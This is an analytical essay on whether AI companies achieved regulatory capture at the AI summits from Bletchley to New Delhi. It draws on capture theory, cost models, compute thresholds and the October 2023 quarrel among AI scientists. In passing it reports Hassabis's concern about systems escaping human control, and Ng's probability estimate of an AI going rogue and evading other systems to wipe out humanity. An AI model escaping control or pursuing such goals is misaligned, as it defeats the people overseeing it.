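# The regulatory capture critique of industry's role at the AI summits

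## What the summits were and what the capture charge says

Since November 2023, governments have held a series of international summits on artificial intelligence and invited AI companies to join ministers, researchers and campaigners there. Critics have said from the start that the companies gained too much from taking part. They argue that a handful of leading developers used the meetings, and the fear of AI catastrophe that surrounded the first one, to shape public policy to their own advantage. This is usually called regulatory capture, but people who apply the term to AI firms often mean different things by it, some of which contradict each other.

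### The summits

The British government convened the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 to discuss frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. About 150 people attended, according to the UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to a joint statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which describes possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the strongest models. The companies present agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and Britain launched an AI Safety Institute, a government body to do this testing.

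Britain and the Republic of Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired the leaders' session by video link, according to a UK Government press release. Ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), fewer governments than had signed at the first summit. In *The AI Summit Series*, Velasco counts voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies among the results of the first two summits. These commitments are published promises that no law enforces.

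France followed with the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where the mood changed along with the name. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (a London defence think tank), complained that the meeting had turned to "boosterism" and dropped the caution of earlier summits.

India convened the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It had the most signatories of the four summits. According to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 91 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the text that the Indian embassy in Belgrade published as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

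Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028 (Swissinfo, 2026).

None of these meetings can make binding law, and what governments agree there becomes a rule only if a parliament or an agency at home makes it one. At Bletchley the governments resolved to cooperate and to build their own policies, while accepting that their approaches might differ. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) describes informal governance, with no permanent staff, an ad hoc secretariat and agendas that each host drives. A company that persuades one host government can therefore affect what dozens of governments spend two days discussing. So a critic who says that industry captured the summits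 has to mean one of two things. Either companies influenced which problems and remedies governments discussed, which political scientists call agenda-setting, or the discussions at the summits shifted the laws that governments wrote afterwards in industry's favour.

### What counts as capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI policy in the United States, distinguishes regulatory capture from industry influence. It defines capture as a policy outcome that both goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers.

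Regulatory capture requires that industry influence make policy worse for the public. If AI companies persuade ministers to adopt a policy that serves the public well, that is influence without capture. Wei and colleagues regard some influence as unavoidable and even desirable, since firms know things about their models that officials do not. If a declaration is vague because twenty-eight governments could agree on nothing sharper, the public may be worse off, but this is an ordinary policy failure unless the companies contributed to the vagueness. Much of the argument about the summits relies on evidence about only influence or only outcomes. A guest list full of chief executives is evidence about influence and an empty communiqué is evidence about outcomes, but together they do not show that industry influence made the communiqué empty.

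A stricter account comes from Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, two Harvard scholars of regulation. During the financial crisis of 2007–2009 they noticed dozens of claims about captured agencies, most of them with little solid evidence behind them. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reserve the word for cases where regulation moves "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and where the industry itself intends this and acts to bring it about. One bad communiqué would not qualify. Anyone who alleges capture should, on their account, do the following:

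- state a model of the public interest, in a form that evidence or argument could defeat;
- show that policy shifted away from that public interest and toward the interest of the industry;
- show that the industry acted, and meant, to bring the shift about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

They call this the gold standard, and they ask anyone whose case lacks one of the components to be careful about what it has established. They think the American example that comes closest is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the defunct agency that controlled entry into air transport, but even there they find the airlines' intent and effect hard to prove.

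It is hard to judge whether industry has captured AI policy because people disagree about what the public interest in AI is. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggested inferring the public interest from the statutes a legislature has passed and then looking for drift away from them. But the summits have no statute behind them, and the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named fourteen goals for AI regulation. If a rule required every powerful model to pass a government test before release, someone who thinks advanced AI could kill millions of people would count it as a public good, even if it also suited OpenAI, while someone who thinks the danger is imaginary would see it as a gift to OpenAI. Evidence about lobbying would not resolve their disagreement, because it is about AI risk.

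Whether a summit shifted policy depends on what governments would have done without it. A summit that produces no rules has shifted policy only if governments would otherwise have made some, and nobody can observe what they would have done. Critics on either side tend not to say what they assume would have happened.

Most allegations of capture fall short on intent and action. Showing motive is not enough, and Carpenter and Moss cite the crime novelist P. D. James's remark that anyone who looks only at motive will find every death suspicious. Showing that a firm gained is not enough either, because a firm may gain from a rule by coincidence, through officials' mistakes, or as a by-product of a policy that serves everyone. They also quote the economist Roger Noll, who observed that all regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is almost certain to find some. In the same book's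 chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter adds that a policy may match an industry's wishes simply because the industry and the public wanted the same thing on that point.

Carpenter and Moss use a letter from 1892 to show the limits of a damning document as evidence. In it, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the commission overseeing the railroads satisfied the popular demand for supervision, though that supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that the commission would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter for decades as proof that the railroads captured their regulator. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows what one interested lawyer predicted, but not whether the commission ever behaved that way. The same caution applies to statements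 by AI executives. When a chief executive asks a government for regulation or welcomes a voluntary code, that may reveal something about intent, but it doesn't establish whether policy changed or why.

Officials may also come to share an industry's assumptions and vocabulary without noticing. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture, and it is probably the form that best fits complaints about the framing of the Bletchley summit. Carpenter and Moss accept that it is possible but hold it to the same standard as other forms. A change in the intellectual climate counts as capture only if it harms the public and firms deliberately worked for it. So if safety campaigners or civil servants would have put catastrophic risk on the Bletchley agenda without prompting from the companies, the companies did not capture that agenda, even if it served them well.

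Carpenter and Moss concede that their standard of proof may miss real cases of capture, but defend it on the ground that people currently allege capture far too often. The risk of missing real cases matters especially for AI. Wei and colleagues chose to interview experts because most information about industry influence is not public, and a test that requires proof of intent favours firms that leave no record of it. An allegation that fails the test is therefore unproven, not necessarily false. The standard is still useful for assessing the summits, because critics who apply it must say which part of the proof is missing.

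### Two charges under one name

The entry-barrier version of the charge is that big AI firms want strict rules because smaller or open rivals could not afford to meet them. The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson makes a general form of this argument in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He argues that when lawmakers write special rules for a new technology, a badly designed rule benefits a few established firms while its costs spread thinly over everyone else. Those firms therefore organise and are likely to shape "the very rules meant to constrain them".

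In the weak-rules version of the charge, the same firms want voluntary rules, vague rules or none, and talk about safety to head off binding law. Olney's letter contains an early form of this idea. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where firms get a rule made less strict, less costly or less vigorously enforced than the legislature intended or the public interest would recommend. This can happen without any law being repealed. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two American banking agencies removed a layer of protection by ruling that state mortgage laws did not apply to federal thrifts and national banks.

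Carpenter and Moss think most of the alarm about capture in recent decades has concerned corrosion, and most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed likewise feared rules that were too weak. One plausible reason is that lower costs suit every firm, so a whole industry can unite behind deregulation, whereas a barrier to entry helps some firms and hurts others, so its supporters have to fight part of their own industry.

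For AI the firms most at risk from a barrier would be start-ups and the developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The two versions lead one to expect different things:

| | If the entry-barrier version is right | If the weak-rules version is right |
|---|---|---|
| Company lobbying | Leading firms press for licences and mandatory tests, in private as well as in public; small and open developers resist | Leading firms praise safety in public and work in private to soften, delay or replace binding duties; many smaller firms want the same |
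| Rules adopted | Binding and expensive to meet, with duties that reach well beyond the leading firms | Voluntary or vague, or binding only where they match what the firms already do; little enforcement |
| Small and open developers | Some close, sell up or stop releasing their models, and compliance costs are a main reason | The rules barely touch them; if they lose ground, the cause lies elsewhere, for instance in the price of computing power |

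Since the columns conflict, evidence for one version is often evidence against the other. For example, the New Delhi Declaration ends with a reference to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles". Critics who hold the weak-rules version would expect roughly that from a captured summit, but it counts against the entry-barrier version because voluntary guidelines keep nobody out of a market.

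According to the UK Government's summary of the Bletchley summit, someone there suggested that governments might in some circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe. Participants left the idea for later summits. If governments had made this a legal requirement for every developer, small firms would have struggled to comply, which would have been strong evidence for critics who say that industry uses regulation to keep out competitors. Critics who say that industry wants weak rules would have found such a strict one hard to explain.

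Executives' public statements are harder to interpret. A chief executive's call for regulation seems to support the claim that companies want rules that keep out competitors, and to weaken the claim that they use safety talk to head off binding rules. But Wei and colleagues report that many industry players who back AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Where that is true, the call for regulation is itself part of the safety talk that heads off binding rules. Only private records, such as draft amendments and meeting notes, can show which reading is correct.

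The two versions could be true of different firms, or of the same firm in different years. An interviewee in Wei and colleagues' study described a hybrid, in which a large company may want the law to codify what it already does, so that it pays nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up. But a critic cannot sensibly press both versions against the same firm over the same rule, because if strict rules and lax rules both prove capture, nothing a government does could count against the charge.

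The remedies also differ. Dickinson recommends restraint, leaving AI mostly to the general law of contract, tort and crime, which no AI company wrote. That makes sense if incumbents are using new rules to keep out competitors. If firms have instead weakened the rules, repeal would remove the remaining constraints, and Carpenter and Moss suggest replacing the framework with one that constrains the industry. Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. A rule can leave the public better off than no rule even after industry has reduced its benefits, so proof that incumbents shaped a safety law would not be a reason to repeal it without a further argument about costs and benefits.

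## How safety rules could protect large firms from competitors

Anyone who claims that firms back safety rules to keep out competitors has to explain why a company would ask the state to impose a burden on it. The standard answer comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Stigler started from the government's power to coerce, which no firm has, and listed what an industry might want from it: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitutes (butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine), and enforced prices.

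Stigler used oil to explain why firms often prefer limits on new competitors to cash subsidies. The United States limited oil imports by quota at the time, which cost Americans $5 billion or more a year in higher prices. By his reckoning, refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. They did not ask for cash because new firms would have entered the business to claim a share.

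His other examples came from licensing. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a new trunk airline start since 1938. The number of licensed interstate trucking firms fell for decades while the freight they carried grew enormously, despite more than 5,000 licence applications a year.

Technical limits can also protect firms from competitors. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana capped a truck's load at 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but at 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Stigler compared weight limits across the states and found that they were looser where farms had many trucks, where railway hauls were long (trucks took less business from railways there) and where roads were good. The last finding could also reflect concern for the roads, since heavy trucks damage poor ones. A technical limit can protect both the public and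 a rival of the regulated firms, and it is hard to tell from the limit alone which of them legislators meant to protect.

Stigler's theory has weaknesses that matter for AI. One ProMarket retrospective judged that his famous sentence overclaims. Another, from 2021, pointed out that industries oppose new regulation too often for the theory to explain how rules begin, and credited it mainly with explaining what happens to them afterwards. Most AI rules are new, so this objection applies to them. Stigler also didn't expect the largest firms to get all the benefits of regulation, because small firms have votes and sympathetic legislators. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4 percent of their daily oil use, against 3.8 percent for the largest.

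### Raising rivals' costs

In 1983, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how a single large firm could gain from a cost that it also has to pay. They compared raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to ruin a competitor and hopes to recover the money later. Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals' fixed costs* summarises their argument that raising a rival's costs is the more credible strategy because it pays off at once and works even if the rival stays in business.

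The model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. When costs rise for the fringe, it supplies less, and customers will pay the dominant firm a higher price for the same output. If the dominant firm sells a quantity *q*, and a slightly stricter rule raises its price by Δ*P* and its own total cost by Δ*C*, then its profit changes by

*q* × Δ*P* − Δ*C*

A firm gains whenever its price rises by more than its own cost per unit does, so it can support a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals enough. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) applied this idea to regulation.

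Hviid and Olczak point out that most of the theory concerns variable costs, which grow with each unit a firm sells. Critics of AI rules tend to overlook this. A yearly safety audit is a fixed cost, which reduces a rival's profit but doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer. A rival that survives therefore has no new reason to raise its price or sell less. Fixed costs help the large firm only if they make a competitor close, sell the business or never enter the market.

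Rules that do some good can also protect large firms from competitors. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a new medicine safe and effective far better than small innovators can, and the American banking reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to leave the business.

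### Sincere allies

A firm that asked openly for protection from competitors would get little sympathy. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained how it can get help from people who want the same rule for honest reasons. After joining a White House council in 1976, Yandle found that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in removing costly rules.

Yandle's title refers to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for such laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, like the laws because they shut the legal competition for a day. The two groups need not meet or agree on anything else. Regulators are content with the laws too, since they are easy to administer. Yandle thought such efforts succeed best where there is a widespread public worry for politicians to address.

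The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has applied Yandle's theory to AI, with AI safety advocates as the Baptists. It cites a Pew poll in which 57 percent of Americans rated the risks of AI to society as high and only 25 percent rated the benefits as high. The worry that the theory requires therefore exists, but the theory doesn't establish whether the worry is justified. Baptists may be right about alcohol, and a closing law might save lives while it enriches bootleggers. A shared interest also doesn't show that the bootleggers brought the law about, which Carpenter and Moss ask critics to prove. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle described his account as "perhaps novel but crude".

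The theory also applies to opponents of regulation. One person may oppose a licensing rule because they believe in open science, while a venture capital fund may oppose it because the fund owns shares in start-ups that would have to comply.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, four large AI developers each spend $1 billion a year, while ten small ones each spend $50 million and earn $60 million in sales. Parliament then requires every developer to test its models and hire auditors, which costs each of them a fixed $20 million a year.

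The large firm's spending rises by 2 percent and the small firm's by 40 percent, which turns each small firm's yearly profit of $10 million into a loss of $10 million. If all ten small firms close, customers who spent $600 million a year with them need a new supplier. If a large firm keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it needs $40 million of new sales to pay for its own compliance. The four large firms together need $160 million, a little over a quarter of the small firms' former sales. If they win all $600 million, their combined profit rises by $220 million a year after paying for compliance.

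If only two small firms close and the rest find new investors, the large firms gain at most $120 million in sales, or $60 million in profit, after paying $80 million for compliance. They lose money even though the rule also hurts their small competitors. So evidence that compliance falls harder on small firms is not enough to show that large firms would want the rule. They would have to expect many closures, or expect the rule to deter strong new competitors.

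Parliament could instead exempt any developer that spends less than $500 million a year. Small firms would then pay nothing, while each large firm would pay $20 million and gain no customers. A developer that grew past the threshold would pay 4 percent of its spending, which might make it hesitate but probably would not stop it. With these numbers, a large firm has no reason to seek the rule as a barrier to entry, though it may have other reasons, such as reassuring customers or preventing something worse.

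A liability rule can exclude competitors for reasons that have little to do with their size. Suppose a developer must withdraw any model it finds dangerous and pay for harm done by copies still in use. A company that runs its model on its own servers can switch it off, and preparing to do so might cost $1 million a year. A company that has published its model's weights cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. If those copies have a 1 in 100 chance each year of doing $5 billion of harm, the company's expected liability is $50 million a year, the whole budget of a small developer.

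| Yearly cost of the rule, as a share of spending (invented figures) | Large firm, closed model ($1 billion) | Small firm, closed model ($50 million) | Small firm, open-weight model ($50 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer pays $20 million | 2% | 40% | 40% |
| Exemption below $500 million | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Liability for models the developer cannot withdraw | 0.1% | 2% | 100% |

The small open-weight firm could never pay $5 billion. It would go bankrupt, so the liability rule might barely deter it unless the law also required insurance, which insurers might refuse to sell. A rich company that publishes its model weights, as Meta did in 2023, would bear the full cost. The rule would then favor incumbents that keep their models closed over those that publish their weights.

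Dean Ball writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that open-weight developers often cannot monitor how people use their models. They also cannot guarantee other safeguards, because anyone with the weights can remove those safeguards, often with very little computing power. Ball thought the benefits of the strongest open models probably outweighed their added risk at the time, but that this could change. If it does, a rule that open-weight developers cannot meet might be good policy, even though closed firms would profit from it.

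### Altman's licence

Critics have most often pointed to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. On 16 May 2023 he told a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and be able to revoke licences. He also proposed safety standards, including tests for dangerous capabilities, and audits by independent experts.

This understandably alarmed people who had read Stigler. Wei and colleagues note that most commentators on AI use "regulatory capture" to mean rules that keep out new competitors, with licences as a typical example.

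But Altman also told the senators that new law should not hold back smaller companies, open-source models or small-scale researchers, although some rules might still apply to them. He said Congress could reserve intensive licensing for systems above a threshold. He suggested that the easiest threshold would be an amount of computing power, which might have to be lowered as algorithms improved, but he preferred one based on what a model could do.

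Altman's proposal is closest to the $500 million exemption in the worked example, and in that form it would have cost OpenAI money without removing any small competitor. Critics who mention the licence but not the exemption misdescribe the proposal. There are two better reasons for suspicion. First, a licence takes time as well as money to get, and the firms waiting for one would be those that had nearly caught up with the leaders, the competitors that leaders have most reason to fear. Second, if Stigler's theory explains how rules develop better than how they originate, an agency that begins by licensing five companies might later find reasons not to license a sixth, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did with airlines. Neither argument shows that Altman intended to keep competitors out.

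Opponents also objected to any such limit. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, published during the Bletchley summit, reported complaints that President Biden's October 2023 executive order had set an arbitrary limit at 10^26 operations, and that similar limits on earlier technologies would have impoverished the world. The order required developers above that limit to report to the government but did not stop them from training anything. Such reporting costs far less than $20 million a year, so it would be a weak barrier to competitors.

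### Does the mechanism fit AI?

Metcalf, in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), argues that AI's features make it especially prone to capture. Stigler's and Yandle's accounts give some reason to agree. A few rich companies can organise more easily than many small ones, and public fear of AI gives them sincere allies. But the start-ups that would lose from strict rules have wealthy investors, who can organise too.

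An economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 rejected the idea that safety rules could protect large firms from competitors. The concept of regulatory barriers to entry, this expert said, "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". If a newcomer needs $1 billion to compete, another $20 million for compliance will make little difference. Only three of the 17 interviews mentioned firms using AI policy against competitors. In one of those, another expert doubted that developers were seeking such protection, because their products were not yet profitable. That reason is weaker now that the leading developers have large businesses to defend.

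The argument about training costs depends on what a strong model costs to train, which has often been much less than $1 billion. Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though it expected future models to be much bigger, according to a note by Mollick that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted. Next to a $30 million training run, $20 million a year for compliance is a serious expense. But a newcomer must raise more than the cost of one run, because it also has to pay for researchers, failed experiments and the servers that run the finished model. The expert was probably right about companies that want to lead the field and wrong about those content to follow a little way behind.

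Lawmakers have usually tried to separate these groups with a compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. This number is convenient because developers can estimate it before training begins, but it measures capability only indirectly. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan published data on how Anthropic's models had improved in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), and the company disclosed that most of its Claude models of that year had used less than 10^26 operations. "In many cases they used considerably less", according to the passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier. The disclosure covers most of the models, not all, so the largest may well have exceeded 10^26 operations.

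A threshold of 10^26 FLOPs would therefore have missed some of the strongest models in the world. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew the same conclusion. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), he said that Anthropic had been proposing a threshold of 10^25 for large developers' models since June. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers and more Claude models would come under the rule.

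David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, sees the same 10^25 threshold as a threat to start-ups. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that in October he wrote that an Anthropic bill with this threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he added that the costs could give better-funded laboratories an edge. He put the threshold about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison, at least for Anthropic, since some of its frontier models are less than ten times above the threshold.

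Sacks's claim about what happens "eventually" is harder to dismiss. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimated that the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and projected around 30 such models within about two years. Ball makes the general point that a fixed threshold comes to cover "smaller firms that might lack the ability to comply". This happens without any lobbying, because computing gets cheaper every year while the threshold in the statute stays the same.

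But better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability. Ball estimates that any given capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year, so a model as dangerous as today's best may soon need far fewer operations. Legislators would then have to lower the compute threshold to keep covering models that dangerous, but raise it to keep covering only the leading companies. Much of the dispute between Anthropic and Sacks is about which of these the law should do.

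Ball's solution is to regulate companies instead of models, so that a firm's duties depend on its size and conduct. Like the spending exemption in the worked example, this would let legislators lower the compute threshold without covering start-ups. Anthropic's proposal, according to the Chinese report of it, already applies only to "large" developers. Whether it would protect Anthropic from competitors therefore depends less on the 10^25 threshold than on how a statute defines "large" and whether anyone revises that definition as smaller firms grow.

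## The 2023 dispute among AI scientists

In the last days of October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit, AI scientists argued publicly over who gains from safety rules. Most of the people involved knew each other well. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, had taught Sam Altman at Stanford. By 2023 Hinton and Bengio feared that AI could cause human extinction. Ng and LeCun thought the fear was baseless and suspected large companies of profiting from it.

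### A one-sentence warning

Hinton resigned from Google at the start of May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). He denied leaving to criticise the company, which he said had "acted very responsibly".

Four weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Hinton, Bengio and Bill Gates, as well as the heads of the three leading AI laboratories: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind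 and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Executives from Microsoft also signed, but none from Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist.

The statement contains no policy proposals, so a signatory could want licences, a treaty or just more research. But executives signed it alongside scientists with nothing to sell, and critics soon asked what the executives wanted from it. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied at once in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, arguing that the greatest risks have historically come from the people who control a technology.

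### The exchange

LeCun and Bengio had already spent a weekend in October arguing on Facebook. LeCun called on a "silent majority" of AI scientists to speak up for the technology, the news site VentureBeat reported. Bengio answered that nobody yet knew how to make powerful AI safe and compared publishing such systems to handing out dangerous weapons. LeCun rejected the comparison, saying that engineers design AI to enhance human intelligence.

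LeCun made the capture charge on Sunday 29 October, in reply to Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT. Tegmark had thanked Rishi Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, for taking the risk of extinction seriously. He had also told LeCun on the social network X that the arguments of Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, among others, "can't be refuted with snark and corporate lobbying alone". In a post that DailyAI reproduced, LeCun replied that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei "are the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment" and were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry".

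LeCun addressed this post to Tegmark. He said that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research. If "your fearmongering campaigns" succeeded, he wrote, a small number of companies would control AI, an outcome he expected Tegmark to dread as well. "Your" referred to the scientists, though some news reports took it to mean the executives. The Decoder's *What is the real risk of AI moving forward* correctly described the scientists as spreading the fear and the lobbyists as using it. LeCun's argument was more or less Yandle's theory, with Hinton and Bengio as the Baptists and three chief executives as the bootleggers.

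Ng was blunter in an interview that *The Australian Financial Review* published on 30 October. The headline used the word "lying", as reproduced in Best of AI's *Google Brain founder says big tech is lying about AI extinction danger* (2023). Some large companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source", Ng said, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He said lobbyists were using that fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reports Elon Musk's reply that the danger lay in supercomputer clusters costing billions, "not some startup in a garage".

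On 31 October, Hinton replied that Ng was calling the idea of extinction "a big-tech conspiracy", which he said did not fit with his departure from Google: "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat." LeCun told Hinton that "you and Yoshua are inadvertently helping" those who wanted to keep AI research "under lock and key" and protect their business by banning open models. The same day, Hinton sarcastically suggested open-sourcing nuclear weapons too, to make them safer.

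Hassabis answered the same day in a CNBC interview that appears in NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. He denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture and sorted the risks of AI into three groups:

- near-term harms such as misinformation, deepfakes and bias;
- misuse by people who turn general-purpose systems to bad ends, which he called a question about "proliferation" and access;
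- the longer-term risk that very capable systems escape human control or pursue the wrong goals.

Hassabis thought governments should start on the last of these early, not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening". His denial is weak evidence by itself, since a firm seeking capture would deny it too. His list is more informative. It included the everyday harms that critics accused the laboratories of hiding, but a rule against proliferation would hurt firms that publish their models and spare firms like his that mostly kept their strongest models closed.

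Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal and chief adviser to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, called the belief in existential risk a "quasi-religious ideology" that was "unmoored from scientific evidence", according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). She said Big Tech was using it to promote its products and "shore up their position". Whittaker and others thought it distracted people from present problems such as copyright theft and lost jobs. Ng and LeCun feared that talk of extinction would lead to too much law, whereas a distraction would lead to too little law on present problems. Whittaker's complaint is therefore closer to the weak-rules version of the critique, although commentators usually count all three as allies.

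Bengio spoke to Business Insider on 2 November, the second day of the summit, for *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023). He said that LeCun and others claimed extinction was not a problem, "but he doesn't know — nobody knows". He also granted part of the critics' case, calling the concentration of power "the number two problem" after existential risk and urging governments to listen to independent voices as well as technology companies.

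Many of the critics signed the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Its 1,821 signatories included LeCun, Ng, Narayanan, founders of the French AI company Mistral, and Amba Kak of AI Now. They conceded that people can abuse open models, but argued that the same is true of closed ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They also warned that rushing into the wrong regulation could concentrate power, and acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should release open models. The statement doesn't dismiss catastrophic risk, so signing it did not mean that a person thought extinction impossible.

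### Three questions in one quarrel

The participants argued about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, whether the executives believed their own warnings, and whether the rules under discussion would favour the executives' firms. These are separate questions, because a firm could believe in a danger that doesn't exist or cynically exaggerate a real one, and in either case the resulting rule might help or hurt it.

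| Argument | Question it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ng: large firms create fear because they dislike open competitors | Sincerity; who gains from the rules | Whether the fear is justified |
| Hinton: he left Google in order to speak freely | The scientists' sincerity | Whether Hinton is right, and what the executives believe |
| LeCun: Hinton and Bengio are helping the firms without meaning to | Who gains from the rules | Whether the risk is real |
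| Bengio: nobody knows that catastrophe can't happen | Whether the risk is real | How likely it is, and which rule would reduce it |
| Whittaker: Big Tech uses an ideology without evidence behind it | The risk; who gains from the attention | Whether the firms' leaders believe it |

Ng's accusation, if true, is a good reason to ignore an executive's testimony about AI risk, but people often mistake such a motive for evidence that the testimony is false. Suppose an executive would warn of catastrophe whether or not the danger was real, because the warning benefits the executive either way. The warning is then no evidence for or against the danger, so someone who thought the danger 5 percent likely before hearing it should still think so afterwards, and has no reason to drop to 1 percent. The motive also has no bearing on an argument that a listener can check without trusting the speaker.

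Hinton's testimony should move a listener more, since he did not stand to gain a market from it. If he was three times as likely to warn if the danger was real as if it was not (an invented figure), a listener who began with odds of 1 to 19, or 5 percent, would move to 3 to 19, or about 14 percent. But the multiplier depends on Hinton's judgement as well as his honesty, so it is close to one for anyone who agrees with LeCun, who thought him honest but wrong.

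Ng did argue about the risk directly in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, which he sent to American senators in December. He estimated the chance that an AI system takes over and kills everyone within a century by multiplying three probabilities: less than 1 in 1,000 that a leading system goes rogue with a goal that involves wiping out humanity, less than 1 in 100 that other leading systems fail to notice or stop it, and less than 1 in 100 that it gains the means to wipe out humanity. The result was less than 1 in 10 million.

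Ng called this a hypothetical illustration and admitted that its assumptions were debatable. The most debatable are the probabilities for the later steps, because each must assume that the earlier steps have already happened. If one leading system goes rogue because of a flaw in a common training method, its rivals may have the same flaw, and a system capable enough to evade them may also be good at acquiring weapons. Changing only those two probabilities, to 1 in 2 and 1 in 10, raises the estimate by a factor of 500, to 1 in 20,000. The estimate also covers only one route to disaster. Still, this is the right kind of argument for the question, because critics can dispute each number without considering Ng's financial interests.

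The numbers reflect a disagreement about the burden of proof. Ng said he couldn't prove that AI won't kill everyone, just as he couldn't prove that radio waves from Earth won't bring hostile aliens. Bengio thought it was dangerous to dismiss the risk without strong evidence that such a catastrophe can't happen. LeCun agreed with Bengio that human-level AI was plausible, perhaps within years or decades, which makes Ng's comparison with aliens seem too dismissive.

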